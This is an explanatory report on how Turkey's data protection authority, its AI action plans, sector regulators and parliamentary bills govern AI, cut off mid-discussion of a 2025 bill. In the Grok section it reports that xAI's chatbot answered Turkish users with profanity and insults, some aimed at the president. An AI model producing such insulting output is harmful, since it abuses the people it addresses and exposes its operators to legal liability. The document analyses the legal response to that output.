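# Turkey's data protection authority (KVKK) and the governance of AI in Turkey

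## What is the KVKK, and what power does it have over AI?

Turkey's data protection authority, the Kişisel Verileri Koruma Kurumu (KVKK), enforces a law that covers any AI system that processes information about identifiable people. The law applies to a bank's credit-scoring model and to a chatbot trained on people's social media posts, but mostly not to a model that forecasts wind speeds for a power plant. Turkey had no general statute on artificial intelligence in force in early December 2026.

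Turkey's parliament, the Grand National Assembly, passed Law No. 6698, the *Personal Data Protection Law*, on 24 March 2016. The law contained no special rules for AI, but its definitions are broad enough to cover it. "Personal data" means any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. "Processing" includes nearly everything one can do to data by automated means, from collecting it to deleting it, so it covers both training a model on customer records and typing a customer's name into a prompt. Most duties fall on the "data controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

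### The authority and its Board

Turks use the abbreviation KVKK for both the data protection authority (*Kurum*) and the data protection law (*Kanun*). Law firms writing in English often reserve KVKK for the statute and call the agency "the DPA" or "the Authority". In this report, KVKK always means the authority, and the statute is called Law No. 6698.

The KVKK consists of a nine-member Board and a presidency with seven departments under a 2018 regulation, according to the legal publisher Mondaq's *Turkey Announces Details of Data Protection Authority's Organizational Structure*. The Board rules on complaints, opens investigations and imposes fines. Parliament elects five of its members and the President of Turkey appoints four, according to Recording Law's *Turkey Data Privacy Laws* (2026). Party groups nominate candidates for the parliamentary seats in proportion to their size. Members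 serve four-year terms and may serve again. The Board chooses its president, who also heads the KVKK. Faruk Bilir, a professor, held the post in late 2026.

Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, describes the KVKK as an independent administrative institution with administrative and financial autonomy. Under Article 21 of the law, nobody may give the Board orders or instructions. The way members are appointed slightly weakens the case for its independence. Four members come from the President and the rest from party groups according to their size, so a President whose allies lead parliament can expect a friendly majority on the Board. This matters in cases where the government itself uses the AI, though it is not evidence of how the Board has voted in any AI case.

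### How the law applies to an AI system

Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal ground. Under Article 5 the default is the person's explicit consent, but the law also allows processing without it in listed cases, such as when a statute expressly provides for the processing, a contract with the person requires it, or the person has made the data public. The alternative AI developers care about most is legitimate interest, which lets a controller process data when its legitimate interests make the processing necessary and the processing does not harm the person's fundamental rights and freedoms.

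Article 6 has a separate, stricter list of legal grounds for processing sensitive data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinion and biometrics. The list does not include legitimate interest, so a face recognition system needs another ground, usually explicit consent or a specific statute.

Article 10 also requires the controller to tell people, when it collects their data, who it is, what it wants the data for, to whom it may pass the data and why, how and on what legal ground it collects the data, and what rights they have. This is hard for a company that gathers text from millions of web pages, because it has no direct contact with the people whose data it collects and no list of their addresses.

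Article 11 contains the only provision that seems written with AI in mind. It gives people a limited right to object to an adverse result produced solely by automated analysis of their data. For example, a loan applicant can object if a lender's model rejects the application and no employee looks at the file.

- The word "solely" lets a controller argue that the right falls away once an employee has signed off on the result, however briefly they looked at it.
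- The result has to be to the person's disadvantage.
- The right arises after the decision, so the lender may let the model decide and wait for complaints. The EU's data protection regulation, by contrast, restricts such decisions from the start.

An applicant who is not satisfied with the lender's response can complain to the Board, but the law requires them to write to the lender first, as the data controller, and allow it 30 days to reply. The Board can also act without a complaint ("ex officio"), as it has done in its AI cases. If it finds a breach, it orders the controller to correct it within 30 days. Where the illegality is clear and the harm would be difficult or impossible to repair, Article 15 allows the Board to stop the processing or the transfer of data abroad. This is the heaviest power the law provides over an AI service, because an order to stop processing Turkish users' data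 would in practice mean closing the service in Turkey, at least temporarily.

### Who is exempt, and what a breach costs

Article 28 of Law No. 6698 exempts large parts of the state. The law does not apply when public bodies with a legal mandate process data for preventive, protective or intelligence work to defend national security, public security or public order. If an intelligence service runs face recognition over a crowd, for example, the KVKK has no power over it under this law. The law also does not apply when courts and enforcement authorities process data for investigations, prosecutions and trials.

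Other exceptions remove only particular rights, and the rest of the law still applies. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists four situations in which people lose the right to object to an automated decision: the prevention or investigation of crime, data that people have themselves made public, supervisory and regulatory duties, and the state's economic and financial interests. Under the last exception, for example, a tax office that scores taxpayers by algorithm may not have to answer an objection under Article 11. The exception for public data also matters to private developers because it removes the duty to inform as well.

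The Board does not fine public institutions either. When an institution breaks the law, the officials responsible face a disciplinary procedure. The KVKK repeated this in an early 2026 announcement on foreign messaging apps in government offices, according to Erdem & Erdem's *Personal Data Protection Bulletin* (2026).

Private controllers can be fined up to TRY 17,092,242 in 2026 for failures of data security, or about $350,000 at the exchange rate of late September. The statute set this maximum at TRY 1 million in 2016, and it rises each year by an official revaluation rate. The maximum is the same for defying an order of the Board, and about a tenth as much for failing to inform people. None of these limits depends on turnover, so a global technology company and a mid-sized Turkish retailer face the same maximum fines.

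The law has no separate fine for processing data without a legal ground. The Board treats such cases as breaches of Article 12, the data security article, which requires controllers to take all necessary technical and organisational measures to prevent unlawful processing as well as leaks. An unlawful AI training set can therefore violate the data security rules even if no data has leaked.

### What the law misses

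Law No. 6698 does not apply to AI systems that use no personal data. This excludes much industrial AI, as well as models built on properly anonymised data, even when their outputs affect people. For example, an insurer could use anonymous statistics to raise prices for a whole district, and residents would have no data protection complaint about the statistics themselves.

The other gap is harm that does not come from the misuse of personal data, even if the system contains some. For example, a warehouse robot may injure a worker, or a chatbot may invent a court ruling or help somebody write malware. The KVKK has no mandate to test whether a model is safe or accurate in general. Only some deepfakes fall into this gap, since a fake video of a real person uses that person's data, but one of a riot that never happened may use no personal data.

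Bilir, the head of the KVKK, appears to see the problem. He called for AI-specific legislation at a conference at Kastamonu University, according to the Turkish news site Haberler's *KVKK Başkanı Bilir, Türkiye'de yapay zekaya özgü kanun gerektiğini söyledi* (30 November 2026). His request is notable because he might have preferred a wider Law No. 6698. A bill to amend that law for AI-generated content had reached parliament in January, according to the law firm CMS's *Türkiye proposes amendment to data protection law* (2026).

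### The guidance, from 2021 to 2026

The KVKK has written a good deal of guidance, starting in September 2021 with recommendations on AI for developers, manufacturers, service providers and public decision-makers. White & Case (2021) summarised the general recommendations, under which those who build and use AI should respect human dignity and fundamental rights and follow principles such as proportionality, accountability, transparency and accurate, up-to-date data. Much of this restates Article 4 of the law. One of the more practical recommendations was to carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people's data, for projects that look high-risk.

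After ChatGPT was released, the KVKK began to address ordinary users. It issued an information note on chatbots on 8 November 2024. According to EY's *Yapay Zekâ* (2025), the KVKK published a notice on 24 February 2025 advising people to keep names, addresses, telephone numbers and identity details out of generative AI systems and to phrase their questions in general, anonymous terms. This advice is sensible, but it relies on users to protect their own data.

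The main text, a guide to generative AI and personal data in the form of 15 questions, followed on 24 November 2025. Gürkaynak, Yıldız Özgökçen and colleagues, lawyers in Istanbul, call it the KVKK's first comprehensive attempt at the subject and stress that it interprets existing law and introduces no new binding rules. According to Mondaq's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data Protection Guide Published*, the KVKK urges controllers to keep records of their processing by mapping or labelling data, so that people can exercise their rights. It wants data protection built in from the design stage, with only necessary data processed by default. It also recommends impact assessments and "red team" tests, in which people deliberately attack a system to find risks that its makers missed.

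The guide does not change the law, so a developer who wants to scrape the web for training data still needs a legal ground under Article 5 to process any personal data collected. Asking millions of people for consent is impractical, so the likely ground is legitimate interest, which has demanding conditions.

1. The developer needs a definite, lawful interest. Under Article 4 the purpose has to be specified and explicit, and "we may find a use for this" would hardly pass.
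2. The scraping has to be necessary for that interest. If licensed, anonymised or simply less data would do, the argument weakens.
3. The scraping must not harm people's fundamental rights. Posts by children, or pages that people meant for a small circle, make this hard to show.
4. Sensitive data needs a ground of its own, since legitimate interest does not cover it.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet at scale. Any large scrape of the web will include data about some people's illnesses or religion, and no filter catches all of it. A developer could defend using a politician's own statement of belief because the politician made it public, but that defense fails for a patient whose diagnosis somebody else posted.

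In March 2026 the KVKK published *İş Yerlerinde Üretken Yapay Zekâ Araçlarının Kullanımı*, a paper on generative AI tools at work. It is largely about "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use outside their employer's control. The law firm Erdem & Erdem warns in *The Use of Generative AI Tools Such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini* that personal devices and unmanaged integrations give attackers more ways in, and that data an employee puts into a prompt may resurface in outputs that third parties can see. The KVKK also notes that Law No. 6698 applies whatever the technology. An employer may therefore have to answer for a customer list that an employee pasted into a chatbot the employer never approved.

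A paper on AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision, came out the same month. Agents fit the law awkwardly because Article 4 ties processing to a purpose fixed in advance, while an agent chooses its own intermediate steps. For example, an agent with full access to a mailbox to book a flight can read many unrelated emails.

In a guide for lawyers published on 22 September 2026, with contributions from the Union of Turkish Bar Associations, the KVKK warns that a lawyer who uploads client files or case documents to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may be transferring personal data abroad under Law No. 6698, according to the news report *Avukatlara ChatGPT, Claude uyarısı*. A transfer abroad needs a legal ground, like any other processing. It also needs either a KVKK decision that the destination country protects data adequately or a safeguard such as a standard contract,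 which the parties must sign and then notify to the KVKK. The law makes exceptions only for occasional transfers. The law firm Gün + Partners (2026) notes that standard contracts have become the most common safeguard, but a solo practitioner with a 20-dollar subscription lacks the bargaining power to negotiate one with OpenAI.

Bilir took a milder tone at the launch. He said that lawyers should process the personal data their work requires, on the right legal ground and in proportion, and that the guide does not tell them to stop, as quoted in Haberler's *KVKK ile Barolar Birliği avukatlar için kişisel veri rehberini tanıttı* (2026). The newspaper Yeni Şafak, by contrast, ran a headline about strict control of AI use on Ürüşan's article *Yapay zekâ kullanımına sıkı denetim* (2026), which sorts the guide into 15 points.

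None of this guidance is binding, so "strict control" overstates the KVKK's power. The Board can fine a company for breaking the law, but not for ignoring a recommendation. The courts have also limited the KVKK's rule-making. According to Mondaq's *Two Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters in Türkiye*, the Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, annulled a 2021 KVKK regulation on certifying data protection officers because Law No. 6698 provides for no such role.

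Guidance can still weigh heavily in a case. Article 12 requires controllers to take the "necessary" measures against unlawful processing but does not list them, so the Board has to judge what was necessary for a given system. If the KVKK recommended impact assessments and red team tests in 2025, a company that did neither and then leaked users' conversations in 2026 will have a hard time arguing that it took every necessary measure. Following the guidance would have given it at least some basis for a defence.

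Under Article 15, the Board can also issue "principle decisions", a stronger instrument, when the same breach is widespread. Gün + Partners lists one from the first half of 2026 on the use of biometric data to track working hours. That decision comes closer to regulating an AI application than most of the texts with AI in their titles.

### Enforcement so far

The KVKK's record on AI is short and consists of investigations. On 11 February 2026 it announced that it had opened one into the voice assistant Google Assistant on its own initiative. Reports had suggested that the assistant may switch on by accident and record private conversations without consent, according to Mondaq's *Quick Read Technology Law Updates in Türkiye February 2026* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Authority opened an ex officio investigation into Google* files the case under AI development,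 among other headings, but whether a microphone recorded people without their consent is an old legal question. The Board can settle it without taking a view on how the underlying model works. By early December 2026 the KVKK had announced no publicly known outcome. It has also opened an investigation into X and xAI over the chatbot Grok.

The likely size of a fine over AI can only be judged from cases that don't involve AI. In *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, Yazıcıoğlu, İslamoğlu Bayer and colleagues (2025) put the highest fine they knew of at TRY 11.5 million, against Instagram in 2024, partly for turning children's private accounts into business accounts without checking age or asking parents. Fines in ordinary cases are far lower. In August 2026 the KVKK fined a global industrial company TRY 1 million after ransomware spread to 797 of its servers and the company failed to report the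 breach in time, according to the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *KVKK'dan veri ihlalini zamanında bildirmeyen şirkete 1 milyon lira ceza* (2026). Days later it fined a restaurant company that had lost the data of 505,337 customers TRY 1 million, or about two lira per customer, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *KVKK'den müşterilerinin kişisel bilgilerini koruyamayan şirkete 1 milyon lira ceza*.

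Fines of this size will not change how Google or xAI builds a product. Even the 2026 maximum is trivial for either company. An order to stop processing data would have more effect, and the Board could in principle issue one in the Google Assistant case if it found a clear breach and harm that is hard to undo.

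## Who makes AI policy in Turkey, and who supervises AI?

As of early December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Technology (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı) makes most of Turkey's AI policy, while the Cybersecurity Presidency, a body under the President, handles AI inside public institutions. This division is about a year old. Before that, the ministry shared the lead with a presidential office. No authority supervises AI as such. The KVKK, the banking regulator, the criminal courts and several others each apply their own law to the AI systems they encounter.

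### The 2021–2025 strategy

The National AI Strategy 2021–2025 took effect with Presidential Circular 2021/18 on 20 August 2021, according to *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*, a summary by the law firm Moroğlu Arseven. A circular instructs public bodies and does not bind companies, so the strategy created no duties for private AI developers. The Digital Transformation Office, which ran digital government projects for the President, led the strategy with the ministry. Their goals for 2025 were for AI to contribute 5% of GDP and employ 50,000 people, and for Turkey to rank among the top 20 countries in international AI indices.

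The programme for the last two years, *ULUSAL YAPAY ZEKÂ STRATEJİSİ 2024-2025 EYLEM PLANI*, shows how the two institutions split the work. It has 71 actions, each with one or more lead institutions and a list of related ones. The ministry comes first among the leads on 15, including visas for foreign talent, a Turkish large language model and national rules for AI. The office comes first on nine, mostly about the state's own data and staff. The KVKK leads none. It is a related institution on five:

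- an inventory of public-sector data and a "Central Public Data Space" for researchers and developers
- better rules on data governance
- a guide to the legal assessment of AI applications, which the Ministry of Justice was to write
- a committee to follow international work on AI
- monitoring of international work on the free flow of data with trust

Action 4.1, which covers national rules for developing, using and selling AI systems, lists the ministries of justice, the interior and trade, but not the KVKK. In 2024, then, the government wanted the KVKK's help with sharing data but gave it no formal part in writing the AI rules.

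The government has not shown that the strategy met its targets. The August 2026 circular that launched the next plan, as quoted in Duyar (2026), *Türkiye Yapay Zeka Eylem Planı'na ilişkin Cumhurbaşkanı Genelgesi Resmi Gazete'de*, mentions important gains but gives no figures. The new plan, Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı's *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı*, ends with a page of achievements: schools now teach AI, the state has supported more than 100 AI projects in three years, the national research computing infrastructure is stronger, and the KVKK has published its guides. These are real activities, but the list gives no figures for share of GDP, jobs or ranking.

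The GDP target was probably never measurable. AI is not a sector in the national accounts, so someone would first have had to define what counts as AI output. As late as 2024, the action plan still called for the statistics institute to review which international AI statistics to adopt, and for TÜBİTAK, the state research council, to study indicators of AI's economic effect. The industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, now expects the new plan to create more than 1 trillion lira (about $20 billion) of economic value. The earlier target of 5% of GDP would be at least three times that every year. The new goal looks less ambitious, although the two figures don't measure the same thing.

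The national rules under Action 4.1 were not in force by the end of 2025, or by early December 2026. The action plan also called for a certification programme for AI risk management and a "Trustworthy AI Stamp". The 2026 plan still lists national test methods and certification standards as future work, so the earlier schemes are very unlikely to have become the national standard, though this doesn't prove that they failed.

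### One office closes, two directorates open

The President abolished the Digital Transformation Office in March 2025, nine months before the strategy ended, which left nine actions without their first-named lead. Three of the nine, including the public data space and the data governance rules, were among the five actions that involved the KVKK.

Two presidential decrees in December 2025 filled the gap. Decree No. 191 gave AI policy to a general directorate in the ministry, now called the General Directorate of National Technology and Artificial Intelligence. Decree No. 192 created the General Directorate of Public AI under the Cybersecurity Presidency. Responsibility is divided roughly by who uses the AI. A private hospital's diagnostic software falls under the ministry's policy, while the same software in a state hospital also concerns the Cybersecurity Presidency.

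Neither change needed a vote in parliament, because the President can reorganise ministries and presidential bodies by decree. The KVKK is better protected because Law No. 6698 established it and gives it its powers, and a decree cannot override a statute. That may be one reason the KVKK survived the reorganisation intact while the office that once led on AI disappeared. Neither decree gave the KVKK a new task in AI.

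### The bodies in the 2026–2030 plan

President Erdoğan presented the AI Action Plan 2026–2030 at a summit in Istanbul on 13 June 2026 (Bıyıklı, 2026, *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan*). It took effect on 18 August with Presidential Circular 2026/9. The plan has 16 actions, and its governance chapter divides the work into four functions.

1. Strategic direction belongs to the National AI Board, which the President chairs. It approves national priorities and yearly implementation plans, steers large investments and settles disputes between institutions over jurisdiction. Each year it is to publish a policy letter for the public and investors.
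2. A Programme Office inside the ministry's AI directorate follows up on implementation. It drafts the yearly plans and runs a public portal with the budget, timetable and a green, yellow or red status for every action. The General Directorate of Public AI takes part where public institutions use the AI.
3. Ethical guidance comes from a National AI Ethics Board with members from the state, companies, universities and civil society. It writes practical guides on subjects such as bias, explainability and human oversight.
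4. The Cybersecurity Presidency coordinates technical safety assessment, together with TÜBİTAK's AI Institute. High-impact systems are to undergo tests before they go live and again at major updates.

Most of this structure was still only planned in late 2026. On 27 August the state news agency reported that Turkey was going to set up the National AI Board, in a story carried by TRT Haber as *"Ulusal Yapay Zeka Kurulu" oluşturuluyor*. Yeni Akit's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan başkanlığında çalışacak! "Ulusal Yapay Zeka Kurulu" oluşturuluyor* (2026) also uses the future tense for the Programme Office and the Ethics Board. No report of a first meeting of the National AI Board seems to have appeared by early December. The Ethics Board is due within the plan's first 12 months, so by about August 2027 if the count starts with the circular. The two general directorates and TÜBİTAK's institute already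 exist, so civil servants can start on the plan before the boards have met.

The Ethics Board does not exist yet, and it will have little power when it does. It can advise, assess ethical questions and forward citizens' complaints, but only the sector regulators can carry out binding inspections and impose penalties. If a municipality's algorithm denied a family social aid, for example, the family could write to the Ethics Board, which would forward the letter to the institution it considers responsible. The family would then depend on what that institution can do under its own law.

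The Cybersecurity Presidency's double role is a more serious weakness. Its General Directorate of Public AI plans and coordinates the state's use of AI, but the presidency also coordinates the safety tests, which would also cover high-impact systems in public institutions. An agency that wants a project to succeed has a reason to test it leniently. TÜBİTAK's part in the tests helps a little, although it is also a state body. The KVKK has too little power over public bodies to make up for this.

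### Where the KVKK fits

The governance chapter does not mention the KVKK or assign it any of the chapter's four functions. It is unclear whether the KVKK will sit on the National AI Board. Under the plan, the President chairs the board's meetings, and the relevant ministries take part with their affiliated, related and associated bodies. Turkish administrative law classes autonomous regulators as "associated bodies" (*ilişkili kuruluş*), and the KVKK is associated with the Ministry of Justice. The President could therefore include the KVKK without changing the plan, but does not have to, because the plan has no list of members and refers only to "relevant" ministries.

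A seat on the National AI Board would be useful to the KVKK but slightly awkward, because a body under the President that settles disputes over jurisdiction fits poorly with the independence of the KVKK's own Board. Law No. 6698 should prevail in a conflict, because the National AI Board is based on a circular, which ranks below a statute. The National AI Board could, for instance, decide that a ministry leads a project, but it could not take a citizen's complaint away from the KVKK. In practice, the pressure would be informal. A regulator that hears in a meeting chaired by the President that a project is a national priority will hesitate to stop it.

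The KVKK's clearest task is in Action 3, on data for AI. The ministry wants at least 2,000 public datasets in a National Data Library, open to everybody and free of personal data, or at least anonymised. Sensitive data, such as health and financial records, would go into secure "data spaces" that only authorised users can enter, under supervision. The target there is three pilot spaces and 25 shared datasets. In coordination with the KVKK, the state is to develop three things: anonymisation standards for AI, conditions for data transfers, and criteria that a secure data space has to meet. (The plan's glossary defines "KVKK" as the statute, but one can hardly coordinate with a statute, so the authority must be meant.)

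Law No. 6698 does not apply to anonymous data, so the limits of the KVKK's power depend on the standard for anonymisation. For example, a hospital dataset without names might still contain each patient's birth date, district and diagnosis. Anyone who knows a patient's birthday and address could probably find that patient's row. Under a strict standard, the file would count as personal data and the law would still protect it, but under a loose one, the hospital could publish it. Once thousands of people had downloaded the file, no order from the KVKK could reverse the disclosure.

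The ministry has a numerical target to meet, while the KVKK will get the complaints if a dataset turns out to identify people, so their interests conflict. "Coordination" does not settle who makes the final decision. The plan also provides for a table that will show which institutions are responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each action. If the KVKK is listed as "consulted" on anonymisation, the ministry can publish despite its objections, though the KVKK could still open an investigation afterwards.

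The KVKK has one advantage over the new bodies because it already handles cases. Complaints to it rose by 51% in 2025, and it imposed more than TRY 352 million in fines that year, according to a summary of its activity report in *Quick Read Technology Law Updates in Türkiye April 2026* (Ceyhan, 2026). These figures cover all data protection matters, and AI is probably a small part of them.

### The other regulators

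The plan leaves binding powers with the sector regulators, so for a company that sells or uses AI today, their existing laws matter more than the new boards.

| Authority | Main law | What it supervises | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVKK | No. 6698 | Personal data | Training data, prompts, automated decisions |
| Banking regulator (BDDK) | No. 5411 | Banks and their risk management | Credit scoring, remote customer checks |
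| Telecoms regulator (BTK) | No. 5809 and No. 5651 | Telecoms networks, blocking of online content | Blocks on chatbot posts |
| Competition Authority | No. 4054 | Cartels, dominant firms, mergers | Pricing algorithms, access to chips and data |
| Advertising Board | No. 6502 | Misleading advertisements | Fake endorsements, false claims about AI products |
| Human Rights and Equality Institution | No. 6701 | Discrimination | Biased hiring or lending models |

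A single system can fall under four of these bodies. If a bank's model turns down too many applicants of one ethnic origin, the BDDK can ask whether the bank controls its model properly, the KVKK whether it had a legal ground for processing the data, and the Human Rights and Equality Institution whether it discriminated. If the bank advertised the model as free of bias, the Advertising Board could act too. Unlike the KVKK, the Human Rights and Equality Institution can fine public bodies, so it may be the better place to complain for someone whom a state agency's algorithm has treated unfairly.

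Most of these authorities deal with AI only when it comes up in a case. The Competition Authority went further and opened an inquiry into the AI sector in April 2026, as Ceyhan notes. A sector inquiry is a study of how a market works. It involves no accusations, but it can lead to investigations of particular firms.

### The Grok case

Several Turkish authorities have dealt with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In July 2025 it began to answer Turkish users with profanity and insults, some of them aimed at President Erdoğan. The Ankara Chief Public Prosecutor opened a criminal investigation, which Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026) covers in a collection of its reports on Grok. Article 299 of the Turkish Penal Code punishes insulting the president with up to four years in prison.

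It is hard to see whom the prosecutor could charge. A chatbot cannot commit a crime, and the Penal Code does not allow criminal penalties against companies, so the defendant would have to be an individual. An xAI engineer who never saw the post had no intent to insult anybody. A user who deliberately provoked the insult might be a more realistic defendant. No indictment was publicly known by early December 2026.

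The access blocks had a quicker effect. Under Law No. 5651, Turkey's internet law, a criminal judge can order blocks on online content to protect national security or public order. The BTK then passes the order on to internet providers and platforms. In July 2025, an Ankara court ordered blocks on particular Grok posts, but Grok itself stayed available in Turkey.

Turkish courts have also blocked at least 12 Grok posts since February 2025 on grounds of national security and public order, according to a count by the monitoring platform Expression Interrupted, cited in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*. The posts dealt with allegations of favouritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation, an irregular academic appointment and fake diplomas. The Stockholm Center for Freedom is an exile organisation critical of the government,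 but even allowing for that, a claim about somebody's diploma is hard to see as a threat to national security, though it may be false or defamatory. Blocking posts is also a poor way to correct an AI system, since the next user who asks the same question may get the same answer in a new post.

On 11 February 2026, seven months after the insults, the KVKK opened an investigation on its own initiative into X Internet Unlimited Company and X.AI Corporation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Authority opened an ex officio investigation*. It announced its Google Assistant case the same day. The KVKK suspected that the companies had not taken the technical and administrative measures that Law No. 6698 requires while developing and deploying Grok, and that they might have processed personal data unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Data Protection Authority launches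 ex officio investigation into Grok AI*. No result was publicly known by early December 2026.

The KVKK's proceeding is the only one of these that covers how xAI built Grok. The prosecutor and the courts dealt with individual answers after Grok had posted them. The KVKK can ask whose posts went into the training data and on what legal ground, and its findings could affect every later answer.

Each authority was applying its own law to a separate question, so they were not in dispute over jurisdiction. If Grok falsely wrote that a named official had bought her degree, she could file a criminal complaint, ask for a block on the post, and, after first writing to xAI, complain to the KVKK that the company processes inaccurate data about her. All three could proceed at once and end differently. The National AI Board's power to settle disputes would not help much here, because the authorities would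 not be in dispute. A duty to share evidence might help more, because the prosecutor and the KVKK may both need the same records from xAI.

None of the authorities had to decide whether Grok was fit for release. The 2026–2030 plan calls for technical assessments before launch, but only for high-impact systems. In the plan, the Ministry of Industry and Technology lists fields such as health, education, credit, biometric recognition and policing, along with applications that directly affect children. A general chatbot does not clearly belong to any of these fields, although millions of people, including many children, may use it in several of them.

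## What happened to the 2024 AI bill and those that followed?

Parliament has not voted on the AI bill of 24 June 2024, and none of the later AI bills seems to have become law by early December 2026. Most are short, and some would be very hard to apply. The government has meanwhile put its own ideas for AI rules into the AI Action Plan 2026–2030, which did not need parliament's approval.

### Why most bills never reach a vote

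Since 2018, only members of parliament have been able to propose laws in Turkey, except for the budget, which the President submits. When the government wants a law, a ministry usually drafts the text and members of the governing party sign it. AGORA, an American database of AI rules, wrongly lists the 2024 bill as a government proposal in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal (Turkish Parliament)* (2024).

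The Speaker sends each bill to a main committee and sometimes to a secondary one for its opinion. The main committee should finish within 45 days, but it faces no penalty for ignoring the bill. If it misses the deadline, the sponsor can ask the full chamber to put the bill directly on its agenda. Çiçek Otlu, an Istanbul member, made such a motion for a bill on demonstrations, according to the minutes of the Grand National Assembly (TBMM). The majority can vote these motions down, so an opposition bill may stay in committee and lapse when the parliamentary term ends. The current term ends in 2028 at the latest.

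### The bill of 24 June 2024

The 2024 bill, No. 2/2234, has eight articles and is about 500 words long in English. Mondaq's *English Translation of the Law Proposal on AI* attributes it to one member of parliament but doesn't give the member's name or party.

The bill's purpose, under Article 1, is the safe, ethical and fair use of AI and the protection of personal data. Article 2 defines AI as "computer-based systems capable of performing human-like cognitive functions". The comparison with humans is a poor test, because a simple statistical formula that decides who gets a loan does not think like a person but can do more harm than a chatbot. Engin, Esendal and Çakmakcı (2024), in *The First Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal in Türkiye Has Been Submitted*, point out that the EU AI Act instead defines AI by whether a system acts with some autonomy and infers its outputs from its input.

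They also found problems with whom the bill would bind. The definitions of "provider" and "deployer/user" do not expressly include public authorities, so a literal reading could leave out a ministry that ranks welfare applicants by algorithm. The definitions do include anyone who uses AI "within their own operations", which might cover private individuals, such as someone who writes a birthday speech with ChatGPT.

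Article 3 lists five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy) with a sentence on each. Article 4 requires risk assessments for all AI systems. High-risk systems also need "special measures", registration and a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets set requirements. The bill does not set those requirements or define high risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Law including business registration requirement* gives autonomous vehicles, medical diagnosis and AI in the justice system as examples. None of these is in the articles, so they probably come from the statement of reasons, which accompanies every Turkish bill and is not binding.

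Article 5 gives "supervisory authorities" the powers they need to monitor compliance. According to Gürkaynak, Yıldız and colleagues (2024), in *Turkiye's Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal*, these powers would include requesting documents, checking conformity and imposing penalties. No article names an authority, which leaves open whether the KVKK, a ministry or a new agency would hold the powers.

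Article 6 sets three levels of fines:

- up to TRY 35 million or 7% of annual turnover for prohibited AI applications
- up to TRY 15 million or 3% for breaches of obligations
- up to TRY 7.5 million or 1.5% for false information

The sponsor evidently took these figures from the EU's negotiations and changed euros to lira, so the top fixed amount was worth just under €1 million in June 2024, not €35 million. The percentages would still hurt a large company, but the bill does not specify whether the fixed amount or the percentage applies. It also sets a fine for prohibited applications but does not prohibit any applications.

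Articles 7 and 8 would bring the law into force on the day it is published and make the President responsible for executing it. From that day, a start-up in Izmir that sells software for reading X-rays, for example, would have to register and pass an assessment, even though nobody had named the registration authority or written the assessment requirements.

A short bill can be defended as a framework for later regulations. Gürkaynak and colleagues themselves recommend a broad AI law followed by specific rules for each sector, because the technology changes quickly. But Turkey's law on administrative offences lets regulations supply the details of an offence only if a statute has first set its scope and conditions, which the 2024 bill does not do for its heaviest fine. Engin and colleagues raise the same objection under the principle of legality, which requires the law to make clear in advance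 what it punishes.

They nevertheless welcomed the bill as a first step. Gürkaynak and colleagues also list arguments made for it in the public debate, such as more trust in AI and clearer responsibility when a system causes harm. *Following the EU's AI Act* (2024), a peer-reviewed report, finds significant shortcomings in the bill and warns against concluding from it that Turkey was actively regulating AI. The warning was fair, since Digital Policy Alert lists the bill as "under deliberation" and records no event after its arrival.

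### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Later sponsors gave up on a general AI law and proposed changes to existing ones.

| Bill | What it would change | Who would be liable | Who would enforce it | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Nothing existing; a new AI law | Anyone who makes, sells or uses AI | Unnamed authorities | TRY 35 million or 7% of turnover |
| November 2025 | Five laws, including the Penal Code and Law No. 6698 | Users, uploaders, developers, service providers | Mainly the telecoms regulator (BTK) | TRY 10 million, suspension, or a criminal sentence |
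| December 2025 | Law No. 5651, the internet law | Uploaders | Prosecutors and criminal courts | Prison |
| January 2026 | Law No. 6698 | Social networks and other platforms | KVKK | 5% of turnover for each item |

The July 2025 bill that some accounts mention is probably the same as the November one. CBC Law's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill Of Law Is On The Agenda* (2025) describes a bill of 23 July that amends the Penal Code and other laws. Its six-hour deadline, wording for deepfake labels and fines match those of bill No. 2/3358, which Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing cybersecurity regulations in an AI legal framework* dates to 7 November. Between those dates, Dusun-Think's *Artificial intelligence regulation submitted to Parliament* (2025) named Halil Öztürk of the Nationalist Movement Party (MHP), an ally of the governing party, as the sponsor of a bill with the same main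 points.

Öztürk sits on the Justice Committee, but this does not seem to have helped. Bill No. 2/3393, which also amends the Penal Code, arrived later, as its higher number shows. The committee's minutes, TBMM's *Adalet Komisyonu Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), show that it had 52 signatures, including the deputy chair's, and that the committee was already debating it on the evening of 4 December 2025.

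The November bill has 11 articles and would give most of its new powers to the BTK. According to Moroğlu Arseven's *Draft Law Proposing Amendments to Certain Laws Regarding Artificial Intelligence*, the BTK could order immediate blocks on AI content that affects public order or election security, with fines of up to TRY 10 million for anyone who does not comply. Turkish courts have used "public order" against Grok's posts about fake diplomas, so this power could easily extend to ordinary political criticism. The bill would also require AI service providers to keep their training data auditable, work to reduce false outputs, test for security flaws and have humans review high-risk uses.

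Under a new paragraph in the Penal Code's article on insult, a user who directs an AI system to commit the crime would be treated as its perpetrator. If the system's design or training made the crime possible, the developer's penalty would rise by half. This looks like a response to the Grok affair, in which prosecutors had no obvious defendant. It would be of limited use there, because insulting the President is a separate crime under a different article. It is also unclear what the increase would apply to, since a developer who never intended an insult has no basic penalty to increase.

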